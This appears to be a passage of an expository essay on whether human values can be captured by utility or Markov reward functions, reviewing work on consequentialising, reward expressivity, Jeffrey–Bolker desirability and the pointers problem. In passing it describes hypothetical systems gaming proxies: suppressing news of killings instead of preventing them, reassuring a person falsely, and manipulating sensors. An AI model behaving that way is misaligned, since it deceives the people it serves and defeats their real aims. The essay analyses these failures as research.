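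Gaps in human preferences do little to weaken the argument from omitted variables. If a machine's objective ignores something that matters according to every function in the set, the machine can produce an outcome that scores below the status quo on all of them. Neth's *Actual Balance* condition already allows for unranked pairs.

### Writing duties into the outcome

Many people think they should keep a promise because they made it, even if breaking it would do slightly more good. Philosophers have a standard method for fitting such views into a function, called **consequentialising**. *Consequentializing moral theories* (Portmore, 2007) describes how to take whatever a theory considers relevant to whether an act is right and treat it as relevant to how good the outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have mostly done this to keep the idea that people should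 bring about the best outcome, while avoiding the counterintuitive implications of utilitarianism.

Suppose a driver has promised to pick up a friend on the way to the airport, but could save ten minutes by leaving the friend behind. If outcomes are described only by arrival times, breaking the promise doesn't affect how they are ranked. The consequentialiser adds "the driver broke a promise" to the description and ranks outcomes with a broken promise lower.

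A harder case is a duty not to break a promise even to prevent two other people from breaking theirs. A function that only counts broken promises gives the wrong answer, because it ranks one broken promise above two. The driver's function has to give special weight to the driver's own promises, and each other person needs a different function that gives special weight to their own.

A comment on the forum post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* extends this to a strict follower of Kant, who may not lie today even to prevent several of their own lies tomorrow. Their utility function must therefore change each day, giving infinite weight to a lie told that day. The comment also points out that nobody can be completely certain that a statement isn't a lie. With infinite weight on lying, the smallest difference in the probability of lying would override everything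 else, just as the smallest gain in safety overrides comfort in lexicographic preferences.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, warns that if every moral theory could be restated as maximising the good, the claim that people should maximise the good would be empty. The same objection applies to the claim that human values are a function. Suppose a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that values apples more than oranges might explain this, but so does a function that gives 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. A function of the second kind can be written for any behaviour, including that of a machine that does nothing, and it does not predict what the shopper will buy next.

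So the charge is correct if the function may depend on anything and may differ for every person and every moment. The claim becomes substantive once we limit the function, for example by fixing in advance which facts it may depend on, or by requiring that the same function apply tomorrow. Some moral views then can't be written as such a function. Brown argues that several kinds of moral theory cannot be consequentialised under a precise definition, while Portmore and others hold that any plausible theory can be. Suppose a theory implies that people sometimes face a choice where every option is wrong. If the right act is the one with the highest score, at least one of any finite number of options is always right, so no function can reproduce the theory.

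Consequentialising doesn't remove preferential gaps either. We can describe the lawyer's and the clarinettist's lives in as much detail as we like, with every duty and right included, and still be unable to rank them.

Even where the method works, it makes specification harder. Neth lets true utility include fairness and justice because his argument doesn't need anyone to write the function down, but an engineer must write it down or have a machine learn it. Such a function exists only because its inputs already contain most of the moral judgement. To penalise "the driver broke a promise", for example, the car must distinguish a promise from a vague remark about giving someone a lift, and recognise when the friend has released the driver from a promise.

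*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* separates whether we can consequentialise a theory from whether we should, and treats the second question as more important. Two theories can agree about every act and still disagree about the reasons. One might hold that the driver should keep the promise because the friend is entitled to the lift, and the other that the driver should keep it because a world with a broken promise is worse. As with the materialist and the believer in souls, sharing a function doesn't settle what makes an act wrong.

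### The preferentist view and the evidence that researchers hold it

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, relies too heavily on preferences. They describe a **preferentist** approach made up of four theses:

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
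3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Gaps in people's preferences count against the first two theses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that many utility functions are too hard to maximise, some even approximately, so an agent with limited time has good reason not to try. In place of the last two theses, they propose that a system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. Those people would still have to combine their preferences, and negotiation may or may not make that easier.

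Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common these assumptions are. They started from four highly cited papers and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They then ranked these by number of citations and kept 94 that dealt with values in more than passing. Two of the co-authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. These are some of the results:

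| Finding | Share of the 94 papers |
|---|---|
| Neither define nor describe what they mean by values | 79% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly | 87% |
| Don't say which group of people's values they mean | 91% |
| Describe values thinly, without social context | 66% |
| Describe values thickly, within their social context | 3% |

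Some of these figures are less surprising given how the sample was chosen. All four starting papers are about training AI systems on human feedback or about closely related methods, so papers that cite them will tend to use preferences and rewards. Smart and colleagues say that the figure for utility maximisation is to be expected. The sample also ends in 2024, so it misses much of the recent work that gives models written principles.

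Some answers are also more reliable than others. Readers agreed 84% of the time about whether a paper used utility maximisation, 75% about whether it defined values, and only 53% about whether its description was thin or thick. The paper puts overall agreement at around 85%, but the 15 figures it lists average about 70%. The review is good evidence that researchers in this tradition rarely explain what they mean by values, but much weaker evidence about how thick their conceptions are.

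A paper can also use a reward function without relying on a theory of value. An engineer who fits a reward model to ratings needs a number to train on, and may agree that the number is a crude summary.

### Thick values

Philosophers call a concept thin if it evaluates something without describing it, as "good" and "preferable" do. Thick concepts, such as honesty, humour and health, both evaluate and describe. If a passenger prefers one driver to another, we learn only the ranking. If the passenger says the preferred driver was considerate, we also learn something about how the driver drove and about which other drivers the passenger might like.

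Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences result from applying such concepts. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options separately by each relevant concept, weighs those evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then decides. Their example is someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. The person can clearly compare the countries on freedom and on security in the first stage, but the second stage may not produce an overall ranking. In that case, the model leaves the options unranked instead of assigning numbers that would rank them.

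Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that treating each concept as a variable in an ordinary value function makes the concepts look simpler than they are. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brings them closer to it. This is a serious problem for specification, but a function can have complicated inputs. The objection to representation comes from the second stage, where the weighing may fail.

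In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the proposal from AI systems to the companies, markets and governments around them. They observe that one person might put a career before relationships out of ambition, and another because of pressure from others. Both rank the options the same way, so a function fitted to their choices would be the same too. But if the pressure stopped, their choices would probably diverge, and only a model that included their reasons could predict this.

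Edelman and colleagues are also dissatisfied with writing values down as plain text. If a system is told only to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction doesn't settle whether helping means giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas. This criticism applies more to short lists of principles than to documents that explain their reasons at length, such as Anthropic's constitution, although even a long document leaves much to interpretation.

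They instead propose **thick models of value**, which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values are correct. A model might accept only criteria that are part of living well, and exclude those that just serve a further goal, such as getting rich. It might require a link to what a community practises, or a plausible account of why people would come to hold the value. It might also require that a new value improve on an old one, for instance by correcting an oversight.

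In a project that Edelman and colleagues describe, Oliver Klingefjord and others used a language model to interview people about difficult questions, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The researchers asked people what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, for example whether it was kind or supportive. They define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Asking people to rank the possible answers would probably have divided them, and asking for their principles might have produced slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

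Any such filter requires someone to judge what counts as a real value, and people who disagree with the judgement will have their concerns left out. A person who sincerely regards "pro-life" as a principle may not accept that it is a slogan for something else. Edelman and colleagues answer that researchers who work with preferences already make similar judgements when they disregard choices made under addiction, or decide which of the endless possible comparisons to ask about. That is a fair reply to anyone who considers preferences neutral, but it doesn't show that the new filters are better. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

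## Can a single reward signal express everything people want?

Someone can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and still have values that an ordinary reward function can't express. The axioms guarantee one number for each whole course of events. With a reward function, that number has to be the sum of the rewards for single steps, and engineers usually let each reward depend only on the current state and action. This kind of reward, called **Markov**, can't depend on anything that happened earlier unless the state records it.

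### Sutton's hypothesis and "Reward is enough"

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the **reward hypothesis**. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes it as the claim that we can understand "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

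*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-authored, suggests a bolder thesis, that intelligence itself, including perception, language and social skill, can arise from maximising a reward in a rich enough environment. To minimise its hunger, for example, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the location.

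This thesis could be true even if many human goals had no matching reward, because it requires only that pursuing some reward produces the abilities. Silver and colleagues warn against confusing the two hypotheses, but Cross and colleagues cite Silver's paper for the claim that reward maximisation can fully describe human preferences. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) respond to the thesis about intelligence by arguing that some important aspects of intelligence require several rewards at once.

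### Painting two rooms

Suppose a robot paints a kitchen and then a hall, and can use amber (a) or blue (b) in each. Its owner wants both rooms to be the same colour and doesn't mind which. The robot's state records only which room it is in.

Let R₁ be the reward for the colour of the kitchen and R₂ the reward for the colour of the hall. If V(ab) is the total for an amber kitchen and a blue hall, then V(ab) = R₁(a) + R₂(b), and likewise for the other combinations. Therefore

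V(aa) + V(bb) = R₁(a) + R₂(a) + R₁(b) + R₂(b) = V(ab) + V(ba).

The owner wants each matching pair to score higher than each mismatched pair, which would make the left side larger than the right. But both sides contain the same four terms, so they are equal, and no choice of rewards can express what the owner wants. This is still true if the second reward counts for less because it comes later, since that changes both sides equally.

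The engineer could give 3 points for each amber room. Two amber rooms would then score 6, and the owner would be happy with them. But two blue rooms would score 0, while either mismatched pair would score 3. If the robot had no amber paint when it reached the kitchen but found some before it reached the hall, it would paint the kitchen blue and the hall amber.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues describe a problem with the same structure. They also describe a larger version, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies (rules that determine what the agent does in each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of courses of events. For each definition, they prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

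They also give an efficient algorithm that solves inequalities like the ones above to find a suitable reward or show that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Because the sets were random, we can infer little from the experiment about how often the problem affects people's actual goals.

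We can easily fix the painting robot by adding the kitchen's colour to the state and giving 1 point if the hall matches it and 0 if it doesn't. Now V(aa) and V(bb) are both 1, and V(ab) and V(ba) are both 0. The reward couldn't express the owner's goal before because the state left out a necessary variable, which was what the robot had already done.

### The axiom that lets rewards add up

Bowling and colleagues show that the same fix works very generally. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, every history h has a utility u(h). We can then define the reward for a step as the utility it adds:

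reward for a step after h = u(h followed by the step) − u(h).

When we add these rewards up, everything cancels except the utility of the complete history (if the empty history has utility 0). A suitable reward function therefore always exists if rewards can depend on everything that has happened so far.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call Temporal γ-Indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same experience t in front of both. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that

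u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that can depend on t but not on A or B. What happened earlier can make the difference between two futures matter less, but it can never reverse which is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markov reward, combined with a discount γ(t), represents them. They have also formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

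The owner of the two rooms violates the fifth axiom. Let A be an amber hall and B a blue one. The owner prefers A after an amber kitchen and B after a blue one, so u(A) − u(B) would have to be both positive and negative.

The theorem therefore shows which assumptions the reward hypothesis needs, without confirming or refuting it. The fifth axiom is implausible as a restriction on what people may care about. An apology is worth more after an insult than before one, and a second dessert is usually worth less than the first. But engineers can often satisfy the axiom easily when they describe a situation, by adding the relevant history to the state.

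The difficulty is knowing which history is relevant. A robot that paints 30 rooms in two colours can produce about a billion different sequences of colours. To make all the rooms match, it needs to remember only the first colour, but an engineer has to know what the owner wants before taking this shortcut. Similarly, a reward model that receives only one conversation can't penalise the fortieth flattering answer in a month more than the first, so someone has to realise that the earlier answers matter and include them in its input.

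### Risk and running totals

A reward can express a task in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, it only has to make the desired policy score highest. This is easy for any policy that doesn't involve chance, because we can reward the actions it takes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, mostly use the strong sense, in which the reward has to rank all policies correctly. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters too.

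One of their results concerns aversion to risk. Suppose a trading program values its total earnings at their square root, so that each extra unit of money is worth less than the last. It can take 5 units for certain or accept a gamble with an even chance of 11 units or nothing. The better choice depends on what it has already earned:

| Earned so far | Value of taking 5 | Average value of the gamble | Better choice |
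|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | ½√11 ≈ 1.66 | Take 5 |
| 100 | √105 ≈ 10.25 | ½(√111 + √100) ≈ 10.27 | Gamble |

A Markov reward has to treat these two situations alike if the state doesn't include past earnings. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. Suppose the totals of two rewards rank all courses of events in the same order. If rewards lose no more than half their value with each step of delay, the second total must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the first. It can't be the square root or logarithm of the first, or any other curved function that economists use to model caution.

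Adding the running total to the state solves the problem. The reward at each step can then be the increase in the square root of the total, so 5 units earn the program 2.24 at the start but only about 0.25 once it has 100. Skalse and Abate mention an exception to their theorem that fits this explanation. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a suitable reward can exist because the whole history can be worked out from the state.

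Silver and colleagues write that a single reward can represent risk-averse goals, which seems to contradict the theorem. But in their set-up the reward comes from the environment and can depend on the entire history, whereas Skalse and Abate hold the states fixed.

### Aims that discount the future differently

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, finds another case in which history matters. His example is a person who can either work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, but each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value with each day of delay. Adding up the two aims gives these values:

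| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the person faces the same choice with the same numbers, and puts off work again. By always following the best plan, the person ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

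Pitis proves that the problem is general. He requires that a person's preferences today about tomorrow match the preferences they will have tomorrow, and that they are indifferent between two plans that are equally good for each aim. If the aims can have different discount rates, no Markov way of combining them can always satisfy both requirements and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The same problem would arise for a household robot that serves a patient person and an impatient one.

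The solution is to store a weight for each aim. After every day, the agent multiplies it by the share of the aim's value that remains after a day's delay. After one day of play, the weight is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Another day of play followed by work is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the person now starts work as planned.

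This makes the agent consistent, but it also lets the first day's preferences govern all later ones. Pitis thinks this would be wrong for a system that serves several generations, since people shouldn't be stuck with their ancestors' preferences. He proposes letting old weights fade gradually. A reward function can express either rule if the state includes history, but choosing between them is an ethical decision.

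### Keeping options open

Some instructions concern what an agent could do, not only what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. A cleaning robot that follows this instruction won't let a door lock behind it, even if it never needs to go back through it.

They prove that in any particular environment, an ordinary reward can express such a task. An engineer could list every place the robot couldn't return from and penalise it for going there. But no single reward works in every environment, except in trivial cases, because a corridor with a way back in one building may be a dead end in another.

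The missing variable here is the set of rules that determines where each action can lead. Skalse and Abate define a type of reward that takes these rules as an extra input. With such a reward, a robot could learn to avoid places from which it might quickly get into danger, which would give it some protection against errors in its training simulator. But the robot would then have to know the rules of its environment, and much of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that an agent can start without knowing them.

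### Goals that a larger state can't capture

Suppose a taxi company wants the shortest average trip, as long as its cars brake hard no more than once per trip on average. It can choose between two ways of driving or toss a coin before each trip:

| | Average minutes | Average hard brakes | Company's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between fast and slow | 25 | 1 | Best |
| Slow | 30 | 0 | Second |
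| Fast | 20 | 2 | Not allowed |

No reward can produce this ranking, however much history it takes into account. A reward gives each complete trip a number, and the coin toss is worth the average of the numbers for the fast trip and the slow one, so it can't be better than both. The closest a reward can come is to count each hard brake as 5 extra minutes, which makes all three options equally good. Bowling and colleagues analyse a similar example and show that goals with such limits can violate the independence and continuity axioms.

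A larger state doesn't help because the limit applies to an average over trips that might happen, and no single trip contains that average. If the company instead limited the actual number of hard brakes in a year, the history would include a running count, and a reward could penalise each hard brake above the limit.

Some attitudes to risk have the same problem. Suppose a passenger scores a way of travelling by its average time in minutes plus 0.2 times the variance, where lower is better. A trip that always takes 20 minutes scores 20, and one that always takes 40 minutes scores 40. A coin toss between them has an average of 30 and a variance of 100, so it scores 50, worse than either trip. Bowling and colleagues describe a case in which enlarging the state is enough to make an agent choose the policy that is best under a penalty for variance. But no reward can rank every gamble as this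 passenger does, because a coin toss can't have a lower expected reward than both of its outcomes.

The passenger may actually dislike the worry of not knowing when the trip will end. That worry happens during the trip, so it is another omitted variable that we can add to the state. If the passenger instead objects to the spread of possible times itself, there is no omitted variable to add.

A history also can't show what an agent would have done in situations that never arose. The owner of a security robot might care whether it would let in a burglar who asked politely, even if no burglar ever comes. Abel and colleagues' inexpressible tasks include a case like this, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that policies are equally good if they lead to the same histories.

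Adding information to the state doesn't help when people can't rank their aims, because every policy still has an expected total reward, which ranks it against every other policy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can't encode goals that are incomparable or incommensurable.

### Using several rewards

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent receives several rewards at each step, such as one for safety and one for speed. If one policy is safer and another is faster, they cannot be ranked without a rule for combining the rewards, so most methods add one. Skalse and Abate prove that, with the states held fixed, a single Markov reward can rank policies in the same order as such a rule only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes rules that give one reward strict priority, maximise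 the lowest total, or meet as many targets as possible.

A list of rewards can sometimes make up for missing history. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that some list of Markov rewards can pick out any given set of policies that don't involve chance. For the painting robot, let the first reward be +1 for an amber kitchen and −1 for an amber hall, and let the second be the exact opposite. We accept a policy only if neither total is negative:

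| Kitchen and hall | First total | Second total | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber, amber | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Blue, blue | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Amber, blue | 1 | −1 | No |
| Blue, amber | −1 | 1 | No |

This gives the right answer although the robot remembers nothing. But a robot that tossed a coin in each room would also average 0 on both rewards, and we would accept it even though its rooms would clash half the time. It is more reliable to have the robot remember the colour of the kitchen.

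*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach directly to human values by learning a separate reward for each one. Its algorithm takes comparisons between courses of events, both overall and on each value, and groups people with similar priorities. It then trains a policy for each group, whereas an ordinary reward model would average away the disagreements between groups.

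But within each group, they assume that people's priorities are a weighted sum of the separate rewards. A weighted sum of Markov rewards is itself a single Markov reward, so the method can't represent a group that refuses to trade any safety for speed. They also assume that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much weight they give it. This may be realistic in medicine, their example, but people who disagree about what counts as fair would need different rewards for fairness, not just different weights. So far, they have tested the method only on simulated societies in two small environments.

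## What are the inputs to a human value function?

A reward often fails to express a goal only because the state leaves something out. The painting robot's state, for example, lacked only the colour of the kitchen. Even a complete list of particles and their positions, which might leave out nothing that people care about, has no entry for kitchens, and nobody has ever had such a list. People care about kitchens, friends and promises, which they identify using their own concepts. The inputs to a value function could therefore be physical facts, or they could be the things that people believe in, some of which may not exist.

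### Utility as a function of physical worlds

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues against a view he calls **reductive utility**. It has three parts:

1. A possible world is a configuration of the basic stuff of physics, such as particles or fields.
2. A rational agent's preferences are a function that gives each of these worlds a number.
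3. The function is computable, which means that a program can work out the number from a description of the world.

Demski worried that he might be attacking a straw man, since he had heard the view only in conversation. But in comments, Ben Pace said he had held it himself, and Daniel Filan said he had found it very tempting.

The second part makes the function much harder to write. Suppose someone gives a world 3 points for each person at ease and subtracts 100 for each person in pain. That scoring formula takes one line, but if the input is a list of particles, the function must also detect which particles make up people and which of those people are in pain. Nearly all the difficulty is in this detection. Demski's examples are beauty and consciousness. If the world consists of quarks and people value beauty, the function must contain its own beauty detector.

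Under this function, the physical facts also settle every moral question, because each world gets exactly one number. If someone knows every physical fact about a lie and still wonders whether it was wrong, reductive utility implies that they haven't worked out something those facts already determine.

Such a function could still exist. People recognise pain in others without knowing particle physics, so some kind of detector is possible. But people had values long before anyone knew about quarks, so a list of quarks is an odd input for describing how people value things.

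### A preference that no program can compute

Requiring a value function to be computable excludes some simple preferences. In Demski's definition, a program receives a margin of error and a description of the world, written as an endless string of digits. The program must eventually stop and give an answer within that margin, so it can read only finitely many digits.

Suppose an agent can press a button on any day. A world where it presses the button is worth 10, whatever the day, and a world where it never does is worth −10. We can write each world as a string with a 1 for the day of the press and 0 for every other day, so 0001000… is a world with a press on day four.

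Suppose a program could compute these values to within 1. Given a string of all zeros, it has to stop with an answer between −11 and −9, perhaps after reading 5,000 digits. Given a string with 5,000 zeros followed by a 1, it reads the same digits and gives the same answer, but the correct value is 10. The same argument applies however many digits the program reads, so no program can compute this function.

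The argument requires an endless future. If the world were certain to end after a million days, a program could check every day. But people could plausibly have such a preference. For example, someone might want humanity to cure a disease eventually, and care much less about when it happens than whether it does.

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who defends utility functions in a review below Demski's post, doubts that we need preferences like this. She objects that they may leave an agent with no best plan. For example, suppose pressing on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing is still worth −10. Pressing a day later is always slightly better, so there is no best day, and an agent that keeps waiting never presses and gets the worst outcome. Demski answers that he wants to allow every coherent preference, to avoid ruling out some that people have.

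### Desirability without complete worlds

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who published it in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who proved its main theorem soon afterwards. In the **Jeffrey–Bolker framework**, value attaches to events. An event is anything the agent can think might be so, such as "I take a taxi" or "nobody ever presses the button". Each event has a probability and a desirability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the rule that connects them. If an event E can come about in several mutually exclusive ways E₁, E₂ and so on, then

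Des(E) = Des(E₁) × P(E₁ | E) + Des(E₂) × P(E₂ | E) + …,

where P(E₁ | E) is the probability of E₁ given E.

Suppose a passenger thinks a taxi has a 20% chance of getting stuck in a jam. A taxi ride has a desirability of 2 with a jam and 9 without one, and a train ride has a desirability of 7. The desirability of taking a taxi is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6, which is higher than the train's.

The passenger can also go into more detail. Suppose that, if there is a jam, there is a 25% chance that the driver knows a side road, and that a jam is worth 5 with the side road and 1 without it. The jam is then worth 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2, as before, and the taxi is still worth 7.6. The rule requires the coarse and detailed estimates to agree, but the passenger doesn't have to start from the most detailed estimates, and a most detailed set doesn't even have to exist.

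Bolker's theorem assumes that any event can be divided further, for instance by whether some coin would land heads, so no event describes a world completely. Demski concludes that an agent can reason about value without describing any world completely, and that tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks, since the agent infers both from experience. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about events.

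The rule implies that an event can't be better than every way it could come about, or worse than all of them. The essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum. For that person, visiting one of the two without knowing which has to rank between them. The essay also points out the advantage that Jeffrey and Bolker's agent can leave out whatever it considers impossible. The best-known rival theory, by the statistician Leonard Savage, requires an agent to rank every combination of circumstances and outcomes, including an act that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

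The framework also makes the button manageable. Demski imagines an agent that starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on day one, 1/8 on day two, and so on. As days go by without a press, the agent can update its estimate with simple arithmetic:

| Days without a press | Probability of a later press | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
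| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

Pressing the button now is worth 10, so this agent presses it at once. It never has to inspect an endless string of zeros.

Kosoy replies that this works only because the probabilities are so convenient. Suppose instead that a machine picks a random computer program at the start, and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. Any given day is easy to simulate. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute. Demski favours a more flexible method called logical induction, in which an agent's estimates may be inconsistent at first but become more consistent over time. He concedes that such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it would eventually press it.

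Another problem with the framework is that desirability mixes values with beliefs. If the passenger hears on the radio that there is certainly a jam, the desirability of the taxi drops from 7.6 to 2, although the passenger still cares about the same things. Even a complete record of someone's preferences between events may not be enough to separate their values from their beliefs. Suppose two passengers care only about whether their flight leaves on time. One thinks a punctual flight and a late one are equally likely, and gives them desirabilities of 1 and −1. The other thinks a punctual flight is three times as likely as a late one, and gives them 2/3 and −2. If they agree about how likely everything else is when the flight is punctual and when it is late, they rank all events in the same order.

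Demski's argument doesn't count against every kind of value function, despite the title of his post. Desirability is itself a function whose inputs are events instead of physical worlds. In a later comment, he agreed that he had shown only that one view has an alternative that may be more useful.

### Caring about what nobody can observe

A machine that adopts a person's desirabilities also adopts their mistaken beliefs. But it can't ignore how the person sees the world, because their values depend on it. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, describes this difficulty in terms of **latent variables**, quantities in someone's model of the world that they infer rather than observe directly. Another person's happiness and the position of an atom in a tree are both latent variables. Wentworth argues that people mostly value latent variables, and that they care about what these variables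 really are, not about their own estimates of them. For example, parents want their child to be happy at boarding school, not just to get letters that make them think so.

This makes values hard to learn. Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds, and the person ranks the worlds from best to worst. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but hardly any of the pictures show it, because the system has no information that it matters. The person therefore ranks this world about as high as a peaceful one. Occasionally the pictures include a news report of a mass grave, and then the person ranks the world low. These rankings fit a function that penalises news about mass graves, and a system that optimised this function would keep killings out of the news instead of preventing them.

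Having people rank the system's actions instead doesn't help much, because they would have to predict what each action leads to. Wentworth adds that some actions might not fit people's concepts, just as premodern people might have been unable to make sense of genetic engineering.

People's own choices also reveal less than one might hope. Suppose someone's value function is a sum with one term for the happiness of each person alive:

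U = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …

If a decision affects only the third person, the chooser only needs to compare f(X₃) under each option, because the billions of other terms cancel out. This is how people can value the happiness of strangers they will never think about. But for the same reason, if nothing they do affects a stranger, we can't learn from their choices how much they value that stranger's happiness.

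In a retrospective on the post, Wentworth gives the example of someone who pays to have their name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If the engraver leaves the name off, the customer will never find out and will be just as pleased, but won't have got what they paid for. A system that learned only from the customer's reactions would treat the two cases as equally good.

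### A helper who knows there are no ghosts

The problem is harder when the latent variable corresponds to nothing in the real world. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. If ghosts do not exist, it is unclear what a helpful AI system should do.

Wentworth presents this as a dilemma. If the system plans with the person's model of the world, its plans will go wrong wherever the model is mistaken. If it plans with a better model, the person's value function may lack one of its inputs.

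For example, suppose someone visits the family grave every week so that their grandmother's ghost won't be lonely, and asks a helper to make sure that the ghost is all right. The helper has at least five options, and each has a drawback:

| Option | What the helper does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the person's model | Arranges more visits for the ghost's sake | It spends effort on something that it knows has no effect |
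| Drop the variable | Ignores the request and pursues the person's other aims | The visits may matter for reasons that don't involve ghosts |
| Satisfy the belief | Assures the person that the ghost is content | It improves the person's estimate and nothing else |
| Translate | Looks for something real that the visits achieve, such as keeping a memory alive | Several translations fit the same behaviour |
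| Tell the person | Explains that there are no ghosts and asks what they want now | The answer may depend on how the helper explains it |

Satisfying the belief is clearly the worst of these, because it repeats the mistake from the genocide example. Telling the person seems best when possible, but a system can't consult people about every doubtful concept, and some people would sincerely refuse the correction.

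Wentworth's dilemma is less severe for a system that has learned from human writing, because such a system doesn't need a single model for everything. It can leave ghosts out of the model it uses to predict events and still represent what a believer means by "ghost", so the missing input is at least well defined. But even understanding exactly what the believer means doesn't determine what the system should do for them when the word refers to nothing in the world.

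### When a better theory drops the concept

A machine can have the same problem with its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the word "ontology" for an agent's model of its environment, including the things the model contains. An **ontological crisis** occurs when the agent adopts a better ontology in which its goal is no longer well defined. For example, designers might give an agent that knows only classical physics the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and specify that goal in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic theory at all. It can now predict the world better, but it can no longer evaluate how well an outcome meets its goal.

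Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensors, which stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because a sensor reading is only a proxy for what the designers want, and the agent may manipulate it.

He proposes instead to translate every state of the new model into the old one and then apply the old function. A computer searches for the translation that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five places. The fourth column below applies de Blanc's translation to his agent's goal, and the last column applies it to a different goal:

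| Place in the new model | Visible to the agent | Place in the old model | Value if the goal is the right-hand end | Value if the goal is the second place from the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Neither end | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Neither end | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Neither end | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Right end | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the answer most people would expect. For the other goal, it makes the middle of the corridor half as good as the target, although nobody decided that it should be. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that the search is not feasible for large models.

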